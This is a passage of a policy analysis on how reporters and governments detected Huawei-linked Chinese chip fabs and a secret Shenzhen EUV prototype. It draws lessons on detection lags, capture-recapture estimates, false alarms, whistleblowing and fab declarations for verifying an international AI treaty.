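Pengjin's lag is unknown because nobody has published a start date. But its cleanroom was still under construction in October 2024, so SemiAnalysis identified the plant before it could have produced anything.

A company's name could also be public for years before anyone published the location of its plant. SwaySure had been in the news for almost three years when the Financial Times described the Guanlan sites in May 2025. By then, the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants were already complete.

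The longest lag in the table depends on a disputed claim. Citing unnamed sources, Tsai and Li report that the plant the Financial Times attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SwaySure. If so, the building was part of a project that had been public since 2022, and the lag of about three years applies only to its location. The newspaper had its own sources and visited the area, so its account is probably the better one, but neither side has published a document that settles the matter.

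Averaging these lags would make detection look faster than it is. A fab that broke ground in January 2025 could appear in a record compiled in December 2026 only if somebody found it within 23 months. If finding it took 40 months, it wouldn't appear until May 2028. Any such table therefore includes only the recent plants that investigators found quickly, and it omits plants that nobody ever finds.

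The publication dates also don't show when intelligence agencies learned about the plants. According to eeNews Europe, Bloomberg's first report on PXW said that the United States was already monitoring the company for breaches of export rules. So officials had noticed PXW before the public did, though nobody has said how long before. Listing dates don't show when officials knew either. Washington listed PXW about two months after Bloomberg's report, but listed SwaySure about two and a half years after its name became public. Officials can know about a plant and still wait to list it, because they need reasons they can publish or are negotiating with Beijing.

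### Which early claims held up

The early reports were more accurate about names and dates than about money or technology. Table.Media relayed a 2022 forecast that SwaySure's factory would be ready in early 2024. The Financial Times later gave 2024 as the year of completion, so the forecast was off by several months at most. Nothing published since has supported the Table.Media article's investment figure of 300 billion yuan.

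The 2020 lead about a 45 nm Huawei line is still unresolved, so it cannot yet be counted as a success or a false alarm. eeNews Europe traces the first reports to August of that year and puts the line in Shanghai, with a 28 nm fab planned at an unspecified location. PXW could be the 28 nm fab, but none of the companies later named as part of Huawei's network is in Shanghai. Huawei may have dropped the 45 nm line, moved it or put it inside a research centre.

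Investigators may have missed chip production at Huawei's research centres, because someone compiling a list of fabs could easily leave out a site registered for research. Tsai and Li report that Huawei has ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, run through eight affiliates. The third phase of one complex in Dongguan, a manufacturing city next to Shenzhen, would cost an estimated $4.3 billion, and another Dongguan site reportedly has six large buildings. Many analysts infer from the centres' size that they could house small-scale manufacturing. A research centre can be expensive without making chips for sale, but $4.3 billion is a lot for one phase of a laboratory.

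Investigators also knew about some plants without knowing what they could do. SMIC's 7 nm phone processor and the TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips surprised outsiders, who learned of them only when laboratories opened finished products.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The clearest known miss was a prototype EUV lithography machine that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory completed in early 2025. The public first heard of it in December 2025, from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype was already running in April 2025, when the chief executive of ASML said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

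Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's EUV machines for the Shenzhen laboratory, according to two people with knowledge of the project. These machines make EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. ASML's most advanced model is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. After failing to match that size, the team made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it now fills nearly an entire factory floor.

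The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters published. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain systems comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and needed almost two more decades to reach commercial production, but the Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the design works.

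The project's managers hid its staff as well as the machine. One recruit, an ASML veteran, received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. A second person independently confirmed that recruits had false cards. The two people said nobody outside the compound was allowed to know what the team was building, or even that the team was there.

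Huawei helps coordinate the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. It keeps its own semiconductor teams apart so that each knows little about the others' work. Staff often sleep on site during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. An engineer could therefore work on one component for months and still be unable to tell a reporter what it was for.

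Even a sharp satellite image of the right building would almost certainly not have revealed the prototype. It stands indoors in a city full of factories, and it needs far fewer utility buildings than a fab. ASML's EUV machines each use roughly a megawatt of electricity, comparable to a large office building. Even if the Shenzhen machine uses several times as much, its power supply would look ordinary.

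The purchases would also have been hard to follow. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Some restricted parts reportedly came from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment for sale on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. Nobody has sold China a complete EUV machine, so there was no order, export licence or service contract for investigators to find.

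Some evidence of China's EUV work was public. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, had joined a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. A careful reader of patents and job advertisements could have concluded that China was putting serious work into EUV. But this evidence concerned Shanghai and Changchun, and it didn't show that anyone had assembled a machine, let alone in Shenzhen.

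People revealed the project, and their accounts are still the only public evidence for it. Reuters had two sources for the central claim and a third for Huawei's role, and published no photograph or document. The Chinese authorities and Huawei didn't respond to its questions. The account fits the patents and recruitment and is detailed enough to be credible, but it remains a claim from one news agency. In mid-2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by Euronext that China had started making its own immersion DUV machines. It again relied on a source, and still attributed the EUV prototype to its December report.

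The prototype is the closest case in this record to a hidden fab, but a fab with thousands of construction workers and hundreds of machines would have been harder to conceal. No one has reported that the prototype needed a new building, and its makers didn't have to produce anything in volume. Still, the case shows that a large team can keep an important piece of chipmaking equipment secret for months in a city that foreign reporters were already watching.

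### The accelerator plant in Xiong'an

In September 2023, a few weeks after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, posts spread across the Chinese internet claiming that China had found a way to make chips without ASML's machines. According to the rumour, Tsinghua University had turned the lithography machine into a giant facility in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, and had achieved production without foreign suppliers. The posts included a picture of a huge construction site.

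The picture showed a different project, the High Energy Photon Source in Huairou, on the other side of Beijing. The China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which had helped design the site, identified it on 18 September, and Fan (2023) reported the institute's denial the next day in *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine*. The facility is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays that scientists use to study materials. Construction started in 2019, four years before the rumour.

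The rumour had a real plan behind it. In 2010 two physicists at Stanford proposed steady-state microbunching, a method in which electrons circulating in a ring form bunches so short that the light they emit adds up. Tsinghua physicists later tested the mechanism with colleagues at a ring in Berlin and published the results in 2021. According to Asia Times, they argued in 2022 that such a ring could supply EUV light for lithography. It might produce about 1 kilowatt, compared with a maximum of 500 watts from ASML's source. In February 2023 one of the physicists met officials and academics from Hebei, the province around Xiong'an, to discuss the idea and look for a site.

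The project therefore had a laboratory result and a possible host city, but no building. Zhang reported in *China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator* that the team was still discussing where to put the factory. Some retellings went further, such as IO+'s *China's new Great Leap Forward*, which said China had embarked on building it. A Shanghai columnist cited by Asia Times objected that a light source alone can't print chips. China would still have needed the lenses and the precision stages that move the wafer.

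Anyone could have checked the picture by measuring the ring. The planned ring was 100 to 150 metres in circumference, or 32 to 48 metres across. *Update on HEPS Progress* (2024) gives the circumference of the ring in Huairou as 1,360 metres, which makes it about 430 metres across. At Sentinel-2's 10 metres per pixel, the planned ring would span three to five pixels and the Huairou ring about 43. The buildings in Huairou were already standing in 2022, so comparing the picture with an image of that site would have settled the question in minutes.

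The rumour combined an accurate report of a plan with a genuine photograph to make a false claim. Most of its parts would have passed a quick check, since Tsinghua was working on the technology, officials had discussed Xiong'an and the building in the picture existed. The only way to catch the error was to establish where the photograph had been taken.

### HSMC, a fab that never opened

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, was a different kind of false alarm, because its site was real and the company advertised it. HSMC started in 2017, planning to invest 128 billion yuan (close to $20 billion) in 14 nm and 7 nm production. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. That December it held a ceremony to mark the arrival of a DUV machine from ASML.

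The company was already running out of money. A court had frozen HSMC's rights to part of the site over a dispute with a contractor, and in January 2020 the company pledged the unused ASML machine to a bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. In July the district government warned that the project had a large funding gap and might stall. Chiang had left by then. The local authorities took over the company later that year, and in early 2021 HSMC, which had never produced a chip for sale, told its remaining staff to leave.

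HSMC would have passed most of the checks that investigators use on the Shenzhen plants. It was a registered company with a local government shareholder, a large building, an experienced chief executive and a foreign lithography machine. A satellite image from early 2020 would have shown real progress, and an analyst who multiplied the planned cleanroom area by a typical output per square metre would have counted thousands of advanced wafers a month that HSMC never made.

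The warning signs were in court filings, which showed that contractors weren't getting paid, and in records showing that the machine had been pledged as collateral. The number of machines also mattered, since one lithography machine can support only a small production line. Pengjin and Pensun have no known production either. Their buildings are much better evidence of an intention to make chips than of actual production.

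### Estimating how many plants are missing

The number of plants that investigators have found doesn't show how many they have missed. If they found seven companies and their methods detect 90 percent of those that exist, the true total is about eight. At 50 percent it is 14, and at 10 percent it is 70. Estimating the total therefore requires separate evidence of the detection rate.

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate it for animals. They catch some fish, mark them, return them to the lake and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. For two lists, the total is

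N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names on both. The formula assumes that being on the first list doesn't affect a name's chance of being on the second.

The first list here is the Semiconductor Industry Association's from August 2023, as Tom's Hardware gives it: Pensun, Fujian Jinhua, SwaySure, PXW and Si'En. The second comes from the South Korean reports of May 2025, which Tsai and Li summarise. It repeats all five and adds Pengjin and DGGMT, a company in Dongguan that reportedly makes mobile chips. The lists have to be compared by company because the first doesn't give a reliable count of each company's fabs. With n₁ = 5, n₂ = 7 and m = 5, the estimate is

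N ≈ 5 × 7 / 5 = 7

Taken literally, this result means that the second list is complete, which is much too good to believe. Whenever a second list contains everything on the first, the estimated total equals the length of the second list, however many companies both have missed. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, because it depends on how many names from the first list are missing from the second, and none are.

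The lists overlap so completely partly because they share sources. The industry association's warning was well known by 2025, and Tsai and Li's account also draws on Bloomberg's 2023 reporting about the same companies. Anyone compiling a new list would have started with the five names already in print. Suppose there were really 20 linked companies. Two independent lists of five and seven would share about 1.75 names on average, which would give the correct estimate of 20. If the second compiler instead copied the first five names and found two more, the overlap would be five and the estimate would fall to seven.

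The size of the error depends on the chance, b, that the second compiler would find a company that wasn't already known. The second list contains two new names, so the first list missed about 2/b companies and the total is about 5 + 2/b.

| Chance of finding a company not already listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 10% | 25 |

Nobody knows b, so the table gives no reason to prefer any of these totals. The standard estimate of seven is the total if the second compiler found every company that the first had missed.

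A third list can be used to test the method. DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) highlights three chipmakers: Pengxin Micro (apparently PXW), SwaySure and Pensun. All three are on the industry association's list, so the two lists give an estimate of 5 × 3 / 3 = 5. If the South Korean reports are right about Pengjin and DGGMT, that estimate is already too low by two.

Other errors would make the estimate too high. If a compiler failed to notice that Pensun and Pengxinxu are apparently the same company, the overlap would drop to four and the estimate would rise to almost nine. A company may also be on both lists without being tied to Huawei. If that is true of Fujian Jinhua, the lists have four and six valid names, and the estimate drops to six. These errors change the estimate by one or two, whereas copying names from earlier lists could make it too low by a dozen or more.

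Even without any copying, some companies are easier to find than others. A big start-up in Shenzhen with city funding and a famous executive will probably be on every list, while a small line inside a research centre may be on none. The overlap then consists mostly of easy cases, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Using two lists based on very different evidence, such as toolmakers' customer records and a systematic satellite search, would reduce this problem, but no such satellite search is public. The estimated total would still leave out any site that neither method can detect, such as the laboratory with the EUV prototype, which had practically no chance of appearing on either list.

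## What the record implies for detecting a hidden fab under a treaty

Several proposals for an international AI agreement would have governments count advanced chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards. The count is complete only if inspectors know about every factory. A country with a secret fab could make AI processors that were never counted, and inspectors who checked every counted chip would find nothing wrong.

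The search for Huawei-linked plants is one of the few publicly documented cases of outsiders looking for fabs that someone wanted to keep quiet. It is an imperfect test of how well a hidden fab could be detected under a treaty, because the backers were mostly hiding who the customer was rather than the fab itself. In the treaty proposals, an "undeclared" fab is one that a country leaves off its official list, whether or not it is hidden.

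### What the proposals claim

Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many approaches "require that secret AI chip production be infeasible." They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because a state could split a large training run among many sites. In their example, 20 data centres hold 5,000 Nvidia H100 processors each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they doubt that anyone could reliably find one. Their approach therefore depends heavily on finding the fabs.

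Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and the paper says that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would "likely" make it feasible to prevent covert production "for years". A one-line note in an appendix table adds, without supporting argument, that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. The feasibility ratings in these tables assume that governments worldwide would act with the urgency the United States showed after the September 11 attacks, and the paper states low confidence in most of them.

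Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a more detailed plan as an illustration, not a policy proposal. To find an undeclared fab, governments would use "national technical means" (a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools) to look for signs of construction. They would also monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs, and settle suspicions through challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites).

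Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a state that tries to use many AI chips at undeclared locations. He thinks some of them could catch at least 90 percent of attempts. But the ones he names, including meters on known chipmaking machines and random checks of known chips, operate at declared sites. His most confident claim therefore doesn't extend to an undeclared fab.

The summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that remote sensing can detect unauthorised chip manufacturing as well as data centres, but the discussion that follows covers only data centres, whose processors give off a lot of heat. The paper also proposes searching customs data for unusual imports of AI hardware. It lists local chip manufacture as a way to evade that search, so a hidden fab would defeat it.

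Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about satellite images. They consider satellite images, open-source information and inspections of suspect sites only supplementary ways to find hidden data centres, because a determined state could evade them. They trust whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies more. They also point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a state that wants to cheat will choose the easiest route. If inspectors accounted for every declared chip, secret production could become the easiest route.

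### Where the Chinese case supports them

SMIC sold 7 nm chips made without EUV machines, so a treaty would have to cover immersion DUV machines as well. The hypothetical fab used earlier to estimate output would need only four of these, less than 5 percent of the number China has recently imported in a year.

This also limits what inspectors could learn from a visit. Wasil and colleagues suggest that if inspectors found EUV machines, they could easily tell what kinds of chips the fab could make. That may be true, but the absence of EUV machines wouldn't show that a fab was making only older chips. They also suggest using floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate an upper limit on output. The Chinese case supports this more modest use. The limit would be loose, but it wouldn't depend on the fab's yield.

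The evidence on insiders is more encouraging. People supplied most of the early leads on the Chinese plants and eventually exposed the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, though it had been running for at least eight months by then. Baker found much the same in the nuclear record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and its ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. It began investigating Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used special powers granted after the Gulf War.

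The Chinese case doesn't show whether states could detect secret fab construction from overhead images. Reporters used satellite images mainly to confirm sites they already knew by name, and governments, which have better images, don't publish their searches.

### How a treaty would change the search

A hidden fab would differ from the Shenzhen plants in ways that make it harder to find, but a treaty would give investigators powers that reporters never had.

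| Condition | In the Chinese case | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Building | In the open | Could be underground or inside an existing factory |
| Machines | Many foreign ones, with records abroad | Could come from stockpiles or domestic makers |
| Publicity | The city fund and contractors named some plants | The state could forbid it |
| Declarations | None required | Every fab on an official list |
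| Inspections | None | Possible at declared and suspected sites |
| Insiders | No protected way to report | A legal channel, though the state could still intimidate people |
| State intelligence | Mostly secret | Agencies could pass tips to inspectors |

The factors in the first three rows make a hidden fab harder to find than PXW or SwaySure, and those in the other four make it easier. There is no way to add them up and tell which effect is larger, so the published lags are neither a best case nor a worst case for detection under a treaty.

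Requiring countries to declare every fab would probably help the most, because inspectors could then prove a violation by finding an undeclared fab, without having to show who owned it. In Shenzhen, reporters could find a building within months and still be arguing years later over whether Huawei controlled it.

The advantage mostly disappears if countries have to list only the fabs that make AI chips. The owner of an unlisted plant could then say it makes 28 nm chips for cars. Inspectors would have to prove which process the plant uses, which is much harder than proving it exists.

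Intelligence agencies could also shorten the lag, since they sometimes learn of a plant before the public does, as reportedly happened with PXW. But an agency may withhold what it knows to protect its source, so a treaty body would benefit only if governments shared their intelligence.

### Warning time

Finding a fab is useful only if other countries have time to respond. Warning time is the date of the fab's first useful output minus the date of detection. If a fab takes B years to build and outsiders need L years from ground-breaking to find it, the warning time is

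W = B − L

If the build takes three years, a detection lag of one year gives other countries two years' warning, and a lag of three years gives them none. They also need time to confirm the finding and argue about it. The next table uses an assumed nine months for this.

| Detection lag | Warning time | After a nine-month dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 15 months remain |
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 months remain |
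| 3 years | None | The fab has been running for nine months |

In the last row, a fab like the one in the output example could have made about 800,000 processors before anyone acted. That assumes it ran at the example's rate from the first day, so the real number would probably be lower.

Reporters took 29 to 40 months to identify Huawei's alleged plant in Guanlan. If a fab took three years to build, detection at that pace would come between seven months before completion and four months after it. Outsiders had more time with Guanlan because the plant was reportedly still at least a year from full operation when it was identified. Export controls may have caused part of the plant's delay by pushing its builders towards untested machines, and a treaty that limited equipment sales could have the same effect.

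A state could also shorten the visible part of the work by using an existing factory, which would let it skip putting up the shell, the stage that is easiest to spot by satellite. If fitting out the inside took 18 months and investigators still needed a year, the warning time would be six months, which is shorter than the nine-month dispute.

The calculation also depends on what counts as useful output, since a few trial chips don't change much. Scher and Thiergart use 100,000 H100s as an example of the hardware for a large training run. The fab in the output example would make 100,000 processors in about five weeks, but its chips are weaker, so matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take longer. Processors also take months to make, so inspectors who caught the first wafers going in would have some time before any were finished.

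The number of processors needed for a training run may also fall. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. If that continued, a run that needs 100,000 processors today would need about 11,000 in two years. A smaller fab, which is easier to hide, could then be enough.

Late detection matters less when a weapon takes a long time to deploy in large numbers. Baker describes Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, which banned the United States and Russia from having ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Washington made its first accusation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. But Russia apparently needed another two years to finish testing it, and five years after the accusation it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 missiles. A fab is different because most of the delay comes before it starts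 working, and its output can then grow quickly.

### False alarms

A search from above would also produce false alarms. Suppose a country has 5,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a hidden fab. Analysts have a method that gives the wrong answer for 1 percent of buildings. It will almost certainly flag the fab, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 4,999. The chance that any one flagged building is the fab is

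0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 2%

Hidden fabs are so rare compared with other buildings that a method that is right 99 percent of the time is wrong about 98 percent of the buildings it flags.

The analysts could apply a second test to the 51 suspects. If it also had a 1 percent error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about half a false alarm would remain on average, and a building flagged by both tests would have about a two in three chance of being the fab. Real tests are unlikely to be independent. Factories that make display screens or solar cells also need clean air, chemicals and a lot of power, so a factory falsely flagged by one test may well be falsely flagged by the next. If the second test repeated 30 percent of the first test's false alarms, 15 would remain, and a building flagged by both would have only about a 6 percent chance of being the fab.

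The example also assumes that a hidden fab exists. If analysts thought there was only a 10 percent chance of one, each building on the first list would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being the fab, so inspectors would nearly always pick the wrong building.

A clean search would be more informative. If inspectors visited all the flagged buildings and found nothing, the 10 percent chance of a hidden fab would fall to about 0.1 percent. That assumes the method catches 99 percent of hidden fabs, and it might do much worse against a state that designed its building to look ordinary. If the method caught only half, the chance would fall only to about 5 percent. Nobody has published an error rate for spotting fabs in satellite images, let alone disguised ones.

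Visiting 50 sites could be easy or nearly impossible, depending on how many inspections the treaty allows. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. At that rate, checking 50 buildings would take almost three years, about as long as it takes to build a fab. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in 2019, and 50 more would be a small addition for a system that size. However, the IAEA mostly visits sites that countries have declared, and a government that has to open dozens of innocent factories may complain of harassment or industrial spying.

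Company records, equipment records and insiders can shorten the list of candidate buildings before anyone asks for a visit. For example, if a tip limits the search to one district with 50 large buildings, the same method produces about 0.5 false alarms on average.

### Would somebody talk?

Optimists can reasonably argue that a fab is too big a project to keep secret, because the state has to keep thousands of builders, engineers and suppliers quiet for years and investigators need only one good lead. Scher and Thiergart add that so few people can build an advanced chip industry that other governments might notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

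Some simple arithmetic shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. If n people know about a violation and each has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 6,000 people know about a hidden fab and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will. If only 100 know, the chance that anybody reports it is about 10 percent.

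Sceptics can reply that a state would aim for the second number by dividing up the work, as Huawei reportedly does with its semiconductor teams. An electrician can know that he is wiring a cleanroom without knowing that it breaks a treaty. People may also stay silent for the same reason, such as fear of the security service. Their decisions would then not be independent, and the formula would overstate the chance that someone talks.

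A treaty could improve these odds. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees confidential access to some of their employer's declarations, regular in-person meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. If those measures raised each person's chance of reporting from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, even a group of 100 would produce a report about 63 percent of the time, though both per-person chances are invented. Access to the declarations could matter even more than the rewards, because an electrician could check whether the site was listed without knowing what it was for.

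The nuclear record partly supports both camps. Baker reports that the IAEA's older inspection system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. But all these secret programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, and the stronger system that followed has had no known major failure.

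Machines that enrich uranium also release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. But he notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. That concentration helps inspectors only while a state needs foreign suppliers, and Chinese fabs are gradually switching to domestic tools.

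Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI systems might invent new ways to make advanced chips. Monitoring today's suppliers would miss these methods. They don't think anyone can now design a system that would withstand this.

The optimists have the better argument about a large new fab that depends on imported machines. The Shenzhen plants were of this kind, and reporters with no legal powers found most of them before they were known to be producing anything. But the sceptics are more convincing when the fab is a small production line in an existing building, equipped from a stockpile. It might be inside a research centre, or next to a legitimate fab that could explain the deliveries and power use, and nothing in the Chinese record suggests that outsiders would find it quickly.

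### Provisions that the case supports

A treaty should require countries to declare all their fabs, including those that make older chips. It should also cover research and pilot lines, because a state could use them to hide production. Each declaration should name the site's owner and operator and give its cleanroom area and number of lithography machines. Governments already know most of this about their own fabs. The operator is the hardest item to check, but a false answer would be a violation that an insider could report.

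A treaty should treat memory and packaging plants the same way. A hidden fab might be of little use without them, so a state would have to hide two or three kinds of plant. This safeguard is imperfect, because Huawei has already worked around part of its memory shortage by redesigning a processor.

The next provision is a register of chipmaking machines. Baker proposes that countries report the locations and serial numbers of the machines that make cutting-edge AI chips. The Chinese case suggests a broader register that covers every immersion lithography machine, whatever node its owner declares. There are far fewer lithography machines than AI chips, and most come from one company, whose sales records would be a good starting point for the register. Domestic toolmakers would have to report their machines on the same terms.

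The register would have to be very nearly complete. If inspectors missed 2 percent of the immersion machines that China imported in 2024 and 2025, they would miss three or four machines, enough or nearly enough for the fab in the output example. Inspectors would therefore have to count the existing machines by hand, including those in storage, before they could rely on reports of new sales.

Scrapped and second-hand machines should also stay on the register, because the EUV team reportedly salvaged parts from old ASML equipment. Baker proposes that inspectors watch owners destroy unwanted machines. For lithography equipment, inspectors should probably also track the lenses and precision stages, because a secret project would most want to reuse those parts.

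Inspectors also need access to the buildings around a declared fab, because a link such as SMIC's reported wafer bridge would let one plant use another's registered machines. The US red flag covers only physically connected buildings, so a treaty should cover neighbouring plots too.

Fab inspections would have a nuclear precedent. After the IAEA's failure in Iraq, many countries adopted stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, under which they declare certain non-nuclear facilities as well, such as those next to nuclear sites, and let inspectors in. At a fab, inspectors could compare the floor plan with the actual building to look for hidden rooms, monitor the exits, and check the production logs.

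Access to suspected sites elsewhere is harder to negotiate. The IAEA's older agreements allowed special inspections, but in practice the agency was expected to have credible evidence of a violation first, so it rarely carried them out. A chip treaty with the same threshold would be of little use, since inspectors often visit a site to get that evidence. Countries could instead agree to let inspectors demand a set number of visits each year without presenting evidence, and to treat a refusal as a violation.

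The visits wouldn't need to be a complete surprise. Under the Additional Protocols, inspectors can generally visit additional locations with 24 hours' notice. A day is long enough to hide documents or send staff home, but engineers need months to install and tune the machines in a fab. Even if they removed a lithography machine overnight, the cleanroom would have an obvious gap.
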